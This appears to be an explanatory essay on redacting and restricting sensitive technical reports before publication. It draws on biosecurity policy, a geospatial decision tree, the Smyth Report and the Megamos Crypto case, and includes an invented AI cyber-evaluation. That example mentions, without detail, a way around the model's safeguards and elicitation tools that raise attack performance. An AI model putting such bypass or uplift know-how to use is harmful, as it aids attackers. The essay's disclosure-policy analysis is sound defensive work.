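# Redacting and Aggregating Sensitive Technical Results Before Publication

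## What is decided before a sensitive technical report is published

A dual-use report is a technical report whose contents could help both legitimate users and people who intend harm. Mapping agencies, software security teams, biology laboratories and companies that test artificial intelligence (AI) models produce them. Before publishing such a report, an organisation must decide whether everyone may read all of it and, if not, which details to remove or make less precise and who may still see them. The full version is the report before any changes, and the public version is the text that everyone can read.

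"Dual use" has its most settled meaning in the life sciences. A 2024 US policy, as reproduced by the University of Illinois, defines dual use research as legitimate research whose results can be used for good or harm. Much ordinary biology fits that definition, so US policy also kept a narrower category, "dual use research of concern". The 2012 definition, which appears in the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, covers research likely to yield knowledge that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has since replaced those rules. The older distinction is still useful for reports because almost any technical document contains something an attacker could use, but a much smaller part of its content would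 make a serious difference to an attack.

### What publication and secrecy each cost

The Federal Geographic Data Committee's *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005), written for organisations that publish maps and location data, compares a facility that stores 50,000 pounds of a hazardous chemical with one that stores 20 pounds. Publishing both quantities would show a saboteur which site to attack, but it would also show residents whether to worry about living next door, and "right to know" laws exist for those residents. The committee leaves open whether the public needs the quantity or only the fact that the chemical is there.

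Attackers read the open literature. In the RAND working paper *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) recount that al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, began an anthrax weapons programme after studying Western biomedical publications. They say the group copied methods from peer-reviewed journals, built a rudimentary laboratory and began culturing the bacterium. The large-scale release it planned never happened. The episode is good evidence that published methods can prompt and guide an attempt, but much weaker evidence that they are enough to complete one.

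Atanda and colleagues use the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, adds the "attention hazard" in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). This is the risk that a report will raise awareness of how people could misuse AI, even if it contains no usable instructions.

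Secrecy mostly harms people outside the organisation that decides on it. Outside users can gain more from data than the organisation that produced them, as the Federal Geographic Data Committee points out, and they may receive the data through intermediaries unknown to the producer. The committee also found that some organisations had cut off access without assessing either the risk or the public benefit. In science, secrecy stops other researchers from checking a result and building on it. For AI, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, and argue that thorough reports help governments avoid both too much and too little caution, and give others time to prepare defences.

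Organisations can also use secrecy to hide damaging information. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years before it left the market, and that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars. Neither company was keeping a dangerous method from attackers, but an organisation with the power to cut a report on security grounds can use the same power to remove a result that merely embarrasses it.

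### Four outcomes, and the means of reaching them

*Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential* describes the decision as "not necessarily a binary (yes/no) one". The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) drew up the tools in this document as part of a framework it proposed in 2007. The framework starts from a presumption in favour of openness, with any restriction "the rare exception rather than the rule". There are essentially four possible outcomes, and the RAND working paper gives nearly the same set.

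| Outcome | NSABB | Atanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Communicate as is, or add context | No action needed |
| Publish a changed version | Remove specific information, or separate the useful science from the dangerous part | Publish without hazardous information, such as methods or sensitive datasets |
| Restrict | Limit access to selected people who need to know | No public release; share with select audiences who need to know |
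| Withhold | Do not publish or otherwise make available to the public | Do not conduct the research |

The last row shows a difference in timing. RAND's process begins when a researcher proposes a project, so its strictest option is not to do the work. An organisation with a finished report no longer has that option and can at most withhold the report.

NSABB treats the date of release as a separate choice. An organisation can hold a report back until an agreed endpoint, such as when the information no longer carries the same risk. It can also treat parts of the same report differently. The Frontier Model Forum sorts the contents of an evaluation item by item, so an organisation may publish the research question but share the details of a model's weakness only with the few people who can fix it.

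Redaction is one of three techniques for producing a changed version of a report. It means removing information and showing that it was removed. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample test question in which black-out labels replace the name of a pathogen and four steps of a laboratory protocol. The label on the missing steps gives their number and approximate length, about 600 words, so readers can still judge how demanding the question was.

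Generalisation replaces a precise detail with a less precise one, such as a range, a category or a region. A mapping agency might lower the resolution of an aerial photograph over a sensitive building, or replace an exact coordinate with an area. The less precise statement must still be true. The Federal Geographic Data Committee tells agencies not to put disinformation into their data. Aggregation combines results into totals, averages or groups so that individual results do not show. A hospital might publish its yearly number of infections without each patient's record.

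Under controlled access, the organisation leaves the text unchanged but gives the full version only to approved people under stated conditions. The Federal Geographic Data Committee describes arrangements that range from giving data to members of the public who identify themselves first, to releasing it only to police, emergency managers and first responders. An organisation often has good reason to combine controlled access with the other techniques, so that the public can read a changed version while the people who must act on the missing details read the full one.

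### Reasons for a cut

A public version may omit a detail because publishing it would help an attacker, help a competitor, or make someone look bad. Readers cannot tell from the omission alone which reason applies.

Official rules already distinguish between some of these grounds for withholding information. The US policy of July 2026 sets up a review body for risky biological research and requires it to publish a report on its recommendations each year. The reports must leave out anything that could damage national security or make research less safe or secure. They must also protect business secrets, intellectual property and sensitive details about identifiable people, but the policy does not list embarrassment as a reason to withhold information.

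AI developers make a similar distinction, though less firmly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' published safety policies, quotes one company's promise to share evaluation results while minimising information hazards and protecting "commercially sensitive information". The reviewers gave the company credit for the promise but asked for redaction criteria to be set in advance, to limit discretion. Contracts can allow more discretion. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the terms of one outside assessment let OpenAI redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms. A clause that broad does not require the company to say whether a redaction protects the public or the company.

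Each ground for withholding a detail needs a different test. A security cut depends on a claim about an attacker, which an expert can examine, and the case for it weakens once someone fixes the flaw or publishes the same detail elsewhere. A commercial cut can be legitimate, since an evaluator may have spent a great deal on a private set of test questions, but nobody should justify it as protecting the public. Cuts to protect a reputation are the hardest to defend, because the detail that damages a reputation is often the finding readers most need. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for hazardous information may become "a cover for selective opacity" if there is no procedure for applying it.

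### What a report on dangerous AI capabilities contains

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the usual subjects: cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research and development, and autonomous action. These evaluations developed alongside more general safety testing. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such evaluations, highlights a proposal by Shevlane and colleagues for evaluating extreme risks, which Phuong and colleagues then turned into practical tests of cyber skills, self-proliferation and self-reasoning.

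Evaluators use several methods, including benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score. In red-teaming, experts try to get the model to produce harmful behaviour. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with a model or a piece of information than with what is already available.

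Whatever the method, a full report has six main parts, and they differ a good deal in how much they would give away.

- The conclusion states what the evaluator believes the model can and cannot do. McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to say which results would show that a capability is present or absent, preferably before the test. A finding of absence needs particular care: the Singapore Consensus judged in 2025 that current tests could not rule out a given harmful capability.
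- The scores give the results, ideally with the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty and a human baseline. Without a baseline, a reader cannot tell whether 60 per cent is the level of a student or of a specialist.
- The test tasks are the questions or exercises themselves. Even one example tells a reader how hard the test was and how closely it resembles a real attack.
- The elicitation method is the set of prompts, tools and training that the evaluator used to get the model's best performance. A low score may reflect poor elicitation and not a weak model, so readers need some account of it. A good method is also a recipe for getting dangerous work out of a model. The Frontier Model Forum found its experts divided: many wanted these methods public, but too few agreed for the forum to recommend it.
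- Transcripts record what the model did, step by step. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that full transcripts help outsiders verify results and spot faulty methods, and that they might also reveal hazardous information.
- Findings about safeguards cover the filters and refusals that are meant to stop misuse, including any way around them. A score from a model with its safeguards switched on can understate the danger if users later find a way past them, so the report also has to state which safeguards were active.

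### An invented example

The following evaluation is invented. No such test took place, and the figures describe no real model. They serve to make each choice concrete.

An independent evaluator tests a developer's unreleased model on 60 computer-security tasks. Some are routine, such as explaining what a piece of code does or finding publicly known flaws. Others are closer to an attack and involve finding unreported flaws, working on industrial control systems (the computers that run equipment in places like power stations and waterworks), or breaking into a network in several steps.

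| Task category | Tasks | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining code | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| Finding known flaws | 16 | 11 | 69% |
| Finding unknown flaws | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Industrial control systems | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Multi-step network intrusion | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| All tasks | 60 | 37 | 62% |

The model solved 37 of the 60 tasks with software tools that the evaluator had built for the purpose, and 22 without them. The full version of the report names the commercial products on which the evaluator tested the model and describes a flaw in one of them that the manufacturer has not yet fixed.

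Several groups have a legitimate reason to see parts of this report. The manufacturer needs a detailed description of the flaw immediately. A regulator wants to know how capable the model is and how much the result depends on the tools. Other evaluators would like the tools so they can check whether they get the same numbers. An attacker would also want the tools and the description of the flaw.

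The same cut can also be made for different reasons. The evaluator could withhold its tools because they make a model better at attacks, or because it sells evaluations and does not want rivals to copy them. If the developer asks to remove the line on industrial control systems, it might argue that three solved tasks out of four will draw attackers to the model, but it might just as easily want to avoid a bad headline. The line rests on only four tasks, so one different result would change the score by 25 percentage points, which is a better reason to explain the figure than to hide it.

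### The order of the steps

The Federal Geographic Data Committee arranged its guidelines as a decision tree, and the sequence suits other technical reports. An agency first decides whether the data need protection. If they do, it tries to change them, and it restricts access only if no change is adequate. It documents its reasoning as it goes.

For a report like the invented example, the evaluator first decides which details are sensitive by weighing how much each would help an attacker against its value to everyone else. It then redacts, generalises or aggregates those details, choosing the smallest change that deals with the danger. Next it tests the changed version. The committee asks the same questions about the altered data as it did about the original, because readers may still be able to work out a removed detail from what remains. This has to happen before release, since nobody can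 take back a document once it is public.

Once the evaluator knows what the public version will omit, it can arrange for the omitted details to reach the people who need them, such as the manufacturer with the unrepaired flaw. Finally, someone checks whether the cuts are material, meaning whether a removed detail would change a reader's view of the report's conclusions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that evaluators keep editorial control and explain whether any redaction affects their conclusions. If the invented public version gave the score of 37 but left out the 22, a reader could not tell how much of the result came from the evaluator's tools. The checker would have to ask for the 22 to be restored or for a plain statement that it is missing.

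## Deciding which details need protection

In June 2005, the Federal Geographic Data Committee published a decision tree that sets a fixed order of questions for deciding whether map data need protection. American organisations had treated similar data in contradictory ways for several years. Domaratz (2005), who co-chaired the working group behind the tree, recalled in *Making Decisions About 'Sensitive' Geospatial Data* that after the attacks of September 2001 some organisations withdrew their data, some tried to sanitise them and others changed nothing. Outsiders sometimes had trouble learning why.

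| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Did your organisation produce the data? | Start a record of the decision and go on | Follow the producer's instructions |
| Would the data help someone choose a target, or plan or carry out an attack? | Go on | Do not protect |
| Is the information unique to these data? | Go on | Do not protect |
| Do the security costs of publishing outweigh the public benefits? | Go on | Do not protect |
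| Would changing the data reduce the risk and still serve the public? | Check your authority to change them | Consider restricting access |
| Do you have authority to change the data? | Change them, then test them again for usefulness to an attacker | Consider restricting access |
| Do you have authority to restrict access, or can a senior decision-maker give it? | Decide how far to restrict | Protection is not authorised |

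The committee accepts protection only when the data meet all three tests in the middle of the tree: they would be useful to an attacker, they are not available elsewhere, and releasing them would harm security more than it would benefit the public. Data that would greatly help an attacker are still published if the same facts are available elsewhere, such as in the telephone directory.

### Working through the tree

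The organisation that produced the data decides which details need protection. Domaratz explained that the producer is best placed to know how useful the data are, who benefits from them and what comparable sources exist. Anyone else follows the instructions that came with the data, and may presume there are no restrictions if there were no instructions. An organisation that builds a new dataset from other people's data checks for itself whether the result is sensitive, and should also ask the producers of any sensitive source. Technical reports often combine sources in this way. An AI evaluator's report contains its own scores, but may also include details of the model's design from the developer and a fault the evaluator found in a third company's product.

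The usefulness test is a study of user needs in which the user is an attacker. The committee worries about specific and current details, such as guards' shift changes, engineering plans or known weaknesses. A facility's existence, location and general layout do not count as sensitive. The committee would be much more concerned about a daily inventory of hazardous material than about a yearly average. It also warns agencies not to assume that expensive or accurate data must be valuable to an attacker, who may manage with an old, rough map.

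To apply the uniqueness test, an agency checks whether the same information is available in other maps, publications, libraries or engineering sources, or can be observed in person. The information itself must be unique, not just the dataset. A thirty-year-old plant, for example, will already appear in thirty years of maps and photographs. Domaratz gives the example of an aerial photograph of Washington that marked a surface-to-air missile battery. An attacker would want to know about the battery, but newspapers had reported it and anyone walking up 17th Street could see it, so there was no case for removing the mark.

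When an audience member asked Domaratz why an agency should make such things easier to find, he replied that the facts were already known and easy to find, and that hiding them would only provide a false sense of security. That is a good answer for a missile battery in plain view, but it is less convincing for public facts scattered over fifty documents, because a report that collects them saves an attacker work. Uniqueness is therefore a matter of degree, and an agency can ask how much time and skill it would take to get the information some other way.

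Whether hiding a detail helps also depends on what other organisations publish. If two agencies hold the same information and only one hides it, an attacker can get it from the other. Domaratz showed images of a single area from organisations that had followed similar advice but hidden different things.

The committee's comparison of harms and benefits covers only information that is both useful and unique. The committee counts three security harms: making an attack significantly more likely, significantly easier, or significantly more damaging. The benefits include productivity, public health, the work of regulators, legal rights such as the "right to know", and the needs of people who have no equally good source at the same price.

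Agencies that are unsure about the security risks can ask the police, emergency managers or the facility's operators. The Federal Geographic Data Committee warns that such advisers "may tend to overestimate the security risks" and are unlikely to consider how much is available elsewhere. It tells agencies to brief their advisers on existing sources before asking for an opinion, to consult the data's users about the benefits, and to make the final decision themselves. The warning makes sense, since advisers such as the police may face blame for an attack that follows publication but not for a planning study that the lack of a map prevented.

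An agency that has decided to protect data still needs legal authority to do so. Some laws oblige agencies to release data unchanged, and giving restricted data to one group can allow others to demand the same data under freedom of information rules. A senior manager or lawyer may grant the authority, overrule the security finding, or conclude that no legal means exists, so the decision tree can end with the agency publishing data it considers dangerous.

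After changing the data, an agency repeats the three tests, starting with usefulness. It can release the new version once that version fails one of them, but it must continue to protect any copy of the original it keeps. The committee bans disinformation but still allows an agency to shift the coordinates of a sensitive feature at random. The shifted coordinates are false, but they aren't disinformation because the agency documents the change, so honest users know not to rely on them when digging.

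The National Academies' *Data Security* (2025), a chapter in a guide to managing airports' geospatial data, reproduces the tree and suggests that airports adopt or develop a similar process. Practitioners have used the tree for twenty years, which suggests that they find its questions sensible. The chapter offers no evidence on whether agencies that follow the tree make better decisions than those that do not.

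### What happened when researchers applied the tests

The three tests come from *Mapping the Risks*, a 2004 RAND study for two US mapping agencies. RAND's researchers also tried the tests on real data. They searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes, offices and initiatives that gave the public geographic information. From these they picked the 629 databases that looked most likely to contain sensitive information about critical sites such as dams, refineries and power stations. They also sampled more than 300 sources outside the federal government to see what an attacker could get elsewhere.

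RAND's mapping specialists first judged on their own that 493 of the 629 databases, or 78 per cent, might contain useful information about critical sites. They then reviewed the contents with colleagues who had studied how attackers choose targets and plan attacks. A "high" rating for usefulness meant that the attack could not go ahead without the information, "medium" meant that the information could help but was not necessary, and "low" meant that it might be nice to have.

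The researchers next rated how easily someone could find the same information elsewhere, and combined the two ratings into a measure of significance. A database was less significant if it had many alternatives.

| Rating | Databases by usefulness | Databases by significance (usefulness and uniqueness) |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 36 | 4 |
| Low | 205 | 66 |
| Very low or none | 388 | 559 |

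One of the cases was an official web page about Houchin, an oil platform 4.1 miles off the California coast. It gave the platform's position, a picture and the water depth. RAND found the position on commercial nautical charts, which have to show it so that boats can avoid the platform, and found pictures on the county planning department's website and in a scuba-diving magazine. Removing the official page would have delayed an attacker by a few minutes.

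The gap between 493 and 4 is the most useful result for anyone reviewing a report. On a first reading, people who knew the data well but had not considered what an attacker needs saw possible danger in more than three quarters of the sample. Agencies that act on that first impression may withhold more than they need to. RAND identified 39 datasets that agencies had withdrawn from public view since September 2001. These included the four with medium significance, but none of the other 35 rated above low. The researchers suggested that the agencies reconsider those 35 restrictions, though they allowed that withdrawal may have been prudent at the time.

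The counts rest on the judgement of RAND staff, who could not open two of the four most significant databases because they were password-protected. The study also left out sensitive information that someone might create by combining sources. More importantly, it looked only at data that agencies had chosen to publish, and they had held back most of the truly sensitive material long before 2001. A new report on unrepaired weaknesses will contain a larger share of dangerous detail, so more than 4 items in 629 are likely to need protection.

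RAND also found that attackers need different information at different stages. Information for choosing and locating a target is abundant, but information for planning the attack, such as internal layouts and current security practices, is scarce. An attacker who cannot get it may switch to another target or weapon. RAND concluded that hiding information alone rarely prevents an attack and works best as a supplement to physical protection.

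### The Smyth Report and what others can work out

Maps describe things that people can often go and see, but most dual-use reports contain knowledge. To judge whether that knowledge is unique, an organisation has to consider what others could discover as well as what they could look up. The US government faced this problem in August 1945, when it published an official account of how it had built the atomic bomb.

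OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a history from the US Energy Department, records that General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, commissioned an account of it from the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The War Department released the account on 12 August, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Smyth argues in the preface, reproduced on the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Smyth Report* page, that citizens are responsible for national policy and can act wisely only if they are informed. He expected few of them to follow the physics, but thought many engineers and scientists could understand it and explain it to the rest.

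In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), Smyth described how the release rules worked. He began with a very complete draft. During the writing, officials drew up criteria for what to include and put them into his orders. Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, then checked the final draft paragraph by paragraph to confirm that the orders justified everything in it. Details therefore needed a justification to be included, whereas the mapping committee's decision tree releases data unless three tests prevent it. Requiring that justification was a reasonable place to start for a wartime report on a new weapon.

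Smyth did not reproduce the wording of the criteria, but his examples show what they excluded. The published report left out the nature of the barriers used to separate uranium by diffusion at the Oak Ridge plant. It also left out an effect involving xenon, which absorbed neutrons and nearly stopped the Hanford plutonium plant from working. Both facts would have greatly helped someone building a weapon but mattered little to a reader who wanted to understand the scope of the project. Details like these are the easiest to remove from any report.

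He justified the rest by what other scientists already knew. Before the American project started, physicists everywhere understood fission, the possibility of a chain reaction and the principles of separating uranium. In his view, the most important revelation was that a bomb could be made, and Hiroshima had already shown that. Any large industrial country with competent scientists could eventually build one, so secrecy could only delay them. The government had to weigh public understanding against how quickly other countries might succeed.

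Even the officials in charge of secrecy supported publication. They expected that a secret known to so many people would leak, and wanted an official account to set the limit of what anyone could say. JF Ptak Science Books (2008), a bookseller's blog, quotes an official involved in the decision who called a carefully prepared statement the lesser evil. The Tolman committee, which Groves set up that November, took the same approach to the rest of the project's papers. According to OSTI, the committee sorted subjects into those to declassify at once, those whose release would serve the country in the longer term, and those to keep secret. Reviewers then compared individual documents with the list, and had declassified about 500 by the end of 1946.

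Physicists at the University of Pennsylvania soon showed how much outsiders could work out. According to a reader's letter in Princeton Alumni Weekly, they had worked on radar and sonar, but not on the bomb, and held seminars to understand the physics behind the Smyth Report. They submitted a book-length manuscript in 1946, but security concerns delayed it until 1948. The group agreed to drop its discussion of implosion, a way of setting off a bomb and then one of the project's most sensitive secrets.

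The episode suggests a practical way to apply the uniqueness test to knowledge that is not yet public, which is to ask whether a small, competent group could find it out from what is already available. The reviewer has to specify the group, because five specialists with a university laboratory and a year can find out things that a lone amateur cannot. If the group would succeed within weeks, hiding the detail does little to stop a capable opponent, although it may still stop a less capable one. The reviewer also has to assume that the group has read the public version. Smyth thought that other countries gained more from the certainty that a bomb was possible than from published details, and any report that announces a success gives readers some of the same certainty.

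He believed the release did the United States and the world a great service, though he was hardly neutral and admitted that nobody could estimate how much the published information had helped other countries. He also wrote that he lost his last doubts when he learned how much spies had passed on. In hindsight, the spying meant that publication did less harm than it otherwise would have, but the officials who decided in 1945 could not have counted on that.

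### A simple comparison of expected harm

Both the mapping committee and RAND ask agencies to weigh security costs against public benefits, but neither supplies a formula. A simple one is to release a detail if

benefit of release > added probability of a successful attack × loss from that attack

This formula is a simplification. The benefit and the probability must cover the same period, here one year. The probability includes only what publication adds, so a detail that attackers can easily get elsewhere adds almost nothing, which is how the formula accounts for the uniqueness test. The formula also assumes that publication doesn't change the size of the loss. If better information makes an attack more destructive as well as more likely, the expected loss from release is the expected loss with publication minus the expected loss without it.

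Suppose that publishing the location of a single industrial site raises the yearly probability of a successful attack by 1 in 10,000, and that an attack would cost $500 million. The expected harm is $50,000 a year. The location's value to local planners, emergency services and neighbours could easily exceed that, so it can be published.

Now suppose the detail is a method, such as a way of disabling a type of control equipment, and it works at 200 similar sites. If it raises the probability by the same 1 in 10,000 at each site, the expected harm is 200 times larger, or $10 million a year. The benefit of publication would have to be 200 times larger too. It usually is not, because most readers need to know only that the equipment is vulnerable, not how to disable it.

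Methods are harder to release than locations for several other reasons. An attacker who learns about one site may attack it instead of another, in which case publication moves the danger and adds little to the total. A method makes every site easier to attack. The owner of a single exposed site can add a fence or a guard, but a method stays useful to attackers until someone has repaired all 200 sites. Attackers can also combine a method with locations that are already public. Finally, the expected cost of $10 million obscures the possibility that one attacker might use the method everywhere at once, at a cost of $100 billion.

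A method does not always multiply attacks in this way, because an attacker with the people and money for only one attack cannot carry out 200. Operators may also need a published method to find out whether their own equipment is at risk. The reviewer should also consider how complete the method is, since a general principle leaves the attacker most of the work. Reviewers of influenza research later asked a similar question, whether the details were "immediately enabling".

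The calculation is least reliable for rare and extreme harms. By a statistical rule of thumb, if an event has not occurred in n trials, its probability could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing from experience that a site's yearly probability of attack is below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 site-years without an attack, or 150 years for 200 sites. Even that record would only limit the total probability of an attack, while the formula requires the increase caused by publication.

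When the potential loss is large enough, uncertainty about its probability outweighs every other uncertainty in the estimate. If an attack would cost $1 trillion, an added probability of 1 in 10,000 a year gives an expected annual harm of $100 million, and 1 in a million gives $1 million. No expert can reliably tell those two probabilities apart for an event that has never happened, so a panel's choice between them largely determines its conclusion.

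It is safer to use the formula to calculate the break-even probability. If publication would be worth $5 million a year and the worst outcome would cost $1 trillion, release breaks even at an added probability of 1 in 200,000. Reviewers can then discuss whether they are confident that the true probability is lower. If they are not, they can withhold the detail without having to estimate the probability precisely. The small-group test also helps because it is based on skills and equipment, which experts can judge better than the odds of an attack.

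The benefits are not much easier to measure. RAND found little research on the value of public access to geographic information. Federal case studies of mapping systems reported savings of between 1.2 and 5.6 times the cost, but those figures covered only savings on existing tasks and left out better decisions and public safety. An agency that puts a dollar figure on a possible attack but no value on public access will withhold too much. RAND advised decision-makers to state at least a qualitative judgement of both the costs and the benefits, and noted that interested parties may exaggerate either one.

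### Testing the invented report

Suppose the full version of the invented evaluation also contains transcripts and one way around the model's safeguards. The evaluator produced this material, so the evaluator decides which details to protect, except for any details of the model's design that came from the developer. The evaluator should put this in the contract before work begins, because a developer might argue that every score derives from its model and therefore falls under its instructions. That would let the developer control the results of a test of its own model.

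| Part of the report | Useful to an attacker? | Available elsewhere? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion and total scores | Barely | No | Publish |
| Scores by category | A little | No | Publish, with the number of tasks |
| Tasks on explaining code and on known flaws | A little | Mostly | Publish |
| Tasks on unknown flaws, control systems and intrusion | Some of them | In part | Describe; protect working attack steps |
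| The evaluator's tools | Yes | Depends on how hard they are to rebuild | Describe; protect the code for now |
| Transcripts | Depends on the task | In part | Sort by task |
| Way around the safeguards | Yes | No | Protect until the developer has closed it |
| Unrepaired flaw in a commercial product | Yes | No | Protect until the manufacturer has repaired it |

An attacker learns from the scores that the model is fairly good at security work, which is somewhat encouraging but doesn't help them carry out an attack. The result for industrial control systems, three tasks out of four, is the most awkward to publish because it may attract attention. The public benefit still outweighs the risk, because operators of waterworks and power stations have at least as much reason as attackers to want the result, and anyone can test the model on similar tasks once the developer releases it.

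The tools are the hardest item to decide on. They raised the number of solved tasks from 22 to 37 and would work against any target within the model's reach, so they count as a method in the calculation above. How unique they are depends on how they work. If they mostly connect the model to ordinary software that security staff already use, a few competent engineers might build an equivalent in a month, and secrecy would delay others only that long. The delay would be much longer if the tools rest on an unusual technique that took two years to develop. The evaluator has a motive to think its own work is hard to copy, so it should ask an outside engineer for an estimate.

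Other evaluators could receive the tools privately, so full publication would add only a fairly small benefit. A description of the type of tools, along with both scores, gives the public most of what it needs.

Transcripts in which the model explains code will mostly fail the usefulness test and can be published. The evaluator has to review individually each transcript in which the model finds a new flaw or breaks into a network, because these record the working steps.

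The unrepaired flaw easily meets all three tests. If the faulty product runs at 200 sites and the earlier figures apply, publishing the description three months before the repair would cause an expected $2.5 million in harm. In return, the public would get technical details that few people apart from the manufacturer can use.

So the evaluator removes the description and tests the report again from the start. The new version still states that the model found an unreported flaw in a named product. A small group of competent researchers who knew which product to examine, and that it had a flaw, might find it in only a few weeks. The name is sensitive too, so it has to stay out until the manufacturer has released a fix and customers have had time to install it.

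## Removing details, for good or for a time

An organisation that decides to protect a detail must still choose how much of it to remove and for how long. In the invented report, the evaluator has so far cut the description of the unrepaired flaw and the name of the product that contains it. A report can describe most technical findings at five levels of detail, so readers could still learn something about the flaw without learning how to exploit it.

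| Level | Example for a software flaw | What readers lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| That something is possible | An attacker could take control of the product | Any reason to prepare |
| How well it works | The attack succeeds nine times out of ten and needs no password | A way to set priorities and judge the claim |
| Kind of method | The flaw belongs to a known family of memory errors | The chance to look for related flaws or put up a temporary defence |
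| Steps | The sequence of actions that sets the flaw off | A way to repeat the work, find mistakes in it and test a repair |
| Exact parameters | The values and code that make the attack reliable | Exact reproduction and ready-made tests |

Reviewers normally cut from the bottom of this scale, because the exact parameters save an attacker the most work and few other readers need them. A waterworks operator can do a good deal with the first three levels and instructions for installing the repair. Scientific readers are worse off without the steps, because nobody can then repeat the work and they have to take the result on trust.

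Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, argues that technical details also help defenders check whether a repair works and choose short-term protections. The team uses published attacks to push for changes that remove a whole class of flaws.

The scale does not work for every finding. Some ideas are easy to carry out once stated, so naming just the kind of method gives away nearly everything. According to Project Zero, attackers who reuse published flaws prefer the ones that need little further work, such as errors in a product's design or logic. A reviewer should therefore ask at each level how much work an attacker would still have to do.

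A report can name the target product without describing the flaw, or describe the flaw without naming the product. Either detail may be harmless until someone also has the other.

### Marking a cut

A label should mark each place where text was removed. With only a general note at the front that some details are missing for security reasons, readers can't tell which claims have lost their evidence. The label should give the kind of information removed, its approximate length and the reason for removing it. If the cut is temporary, the label should also give the date or event that will end it. For a very short cut, the length should be vague, because knowing the exact length of a missing name helps readers guess it.

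Labels also have to distinguish what the author is withholding from what the author doesn't know. Anthropic, the AI developer, keeps a public record of software flaws that its Claude models have found. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that each underlying file uses the same empty value for unknown facts and facts the company chose to leave out. A reader who later opens the file cannot tell the two apart. The company handles corrections better. If it publishes a wrong reference number for a flaw, it leaves the number visible with a line through it.

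A labelled blank is enough when the rest of the argument doesn't depend on the missing text. When it does, a summary at a higher level of the scale is better. A summary also helps when so many blanks would make a passage unreadable. The author has to mark it as a summary so that nobody mistakes it for the original wording. If any accurate summary would reveal the secret, a blank is better.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic provide a good example in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. One of the company's models had found a flaw in a program that runs virtual machines, which are simulated computers sharing one physical machine. Nobody had repaired the flaw, so they did not name the program or explain the details. They did give the general type of error, the reason for withholding the rest, and the fact that the model had failed to turn the flaw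 into a working attack. That failure makes the finding less impressive, and a redaction with no explanation would have hidden it.

### The Megamos Crypto paper

Some details need to stay out indefinitely. The Smyth Report left out the barriers used to separate uranium, and no repair could have made those facts safe to publish, because they would have been just as useful to a bomb-maker ten years later. Details about weaknesses in physical equipment can need to stay out for nearly as long, since the owner may have to replace the equipment to remove the weakness.

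In 2013 Roel Verdult and Barış Ege of Radboud University Nijmegen and Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham had a paper accepted by the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading security conference. The paper described weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a chip-based system that checks a car key's identity before the engine can start. Volkswagen and the French defence group Thales, which had developed the system's secret algorithm, asked the High Court in London to intervene (Bitdefender, 2015).

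The companies wanted the paper cut before publication, but the researchers insisted on publishing it unedited. On 25 June 2013 Mr Justice Birss granted a temporary order against publication, in a judgment that The IPKat's *Can you Tango with a Megamos?* (2013) called unusually short at 46 paragraphs. He was concerned that the paper would make car crime easier.

King and Henderson (2015), in *Message from the 22nd USENIX Security Symposium Program Chair*, record that the order covered "key sections" of Verdult, Garcia and Ege's *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (2015) and bound the authors, their institutions and anyone who helped them. The authors withdrew the whole paper. The conference page announced a talk in its place on the work's background and context, without its technical core. The full-length paper came out in August 2015, two years late, in a supplement to the original proceedings.

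The court's order withheld the algorithm and the steps of the attack, but the public lawsuit had already revealed to everyone, including car thieves, that researchers had broken the system and that Volkswagen took the result seriously. Anyone with the skill to repeat the research therefore had a strong hint that it would succeed, while other scientists could not check it. Whether the delay prevented any thefts is unknown, so the case is poor evidence that such orders work. It is better evidence of the harm done when the parties cannot agree on what to cut, since the order allowed an edited paper in 2013 and none appeared.

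The researchers had also warned too few people. According to Motor Law (2013), they told a company behind the technology early, but Volkswagen learned of the problem only shortly before the conference. A component maker cannot protect drivers on its own. Volkswagen had little time to assess the paper or agree with the researchers on what to remove, and a court order was the quickest way to get more time.

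Permanently removing a detail is easiest to defend when no fix will end the danger and the conclusion holds without it. Exact parameters often meet both conditions, but procedural steps usually fail the second because they are the evidence for the conclusion.

### Deadlines for software flaws

Software flaws are different because a repair ends most of the danger. A researcher can tell the product's vendor and withhold the details from the public until later. Deciding when to publish is hard if the vendor is slow to repair the flaw.

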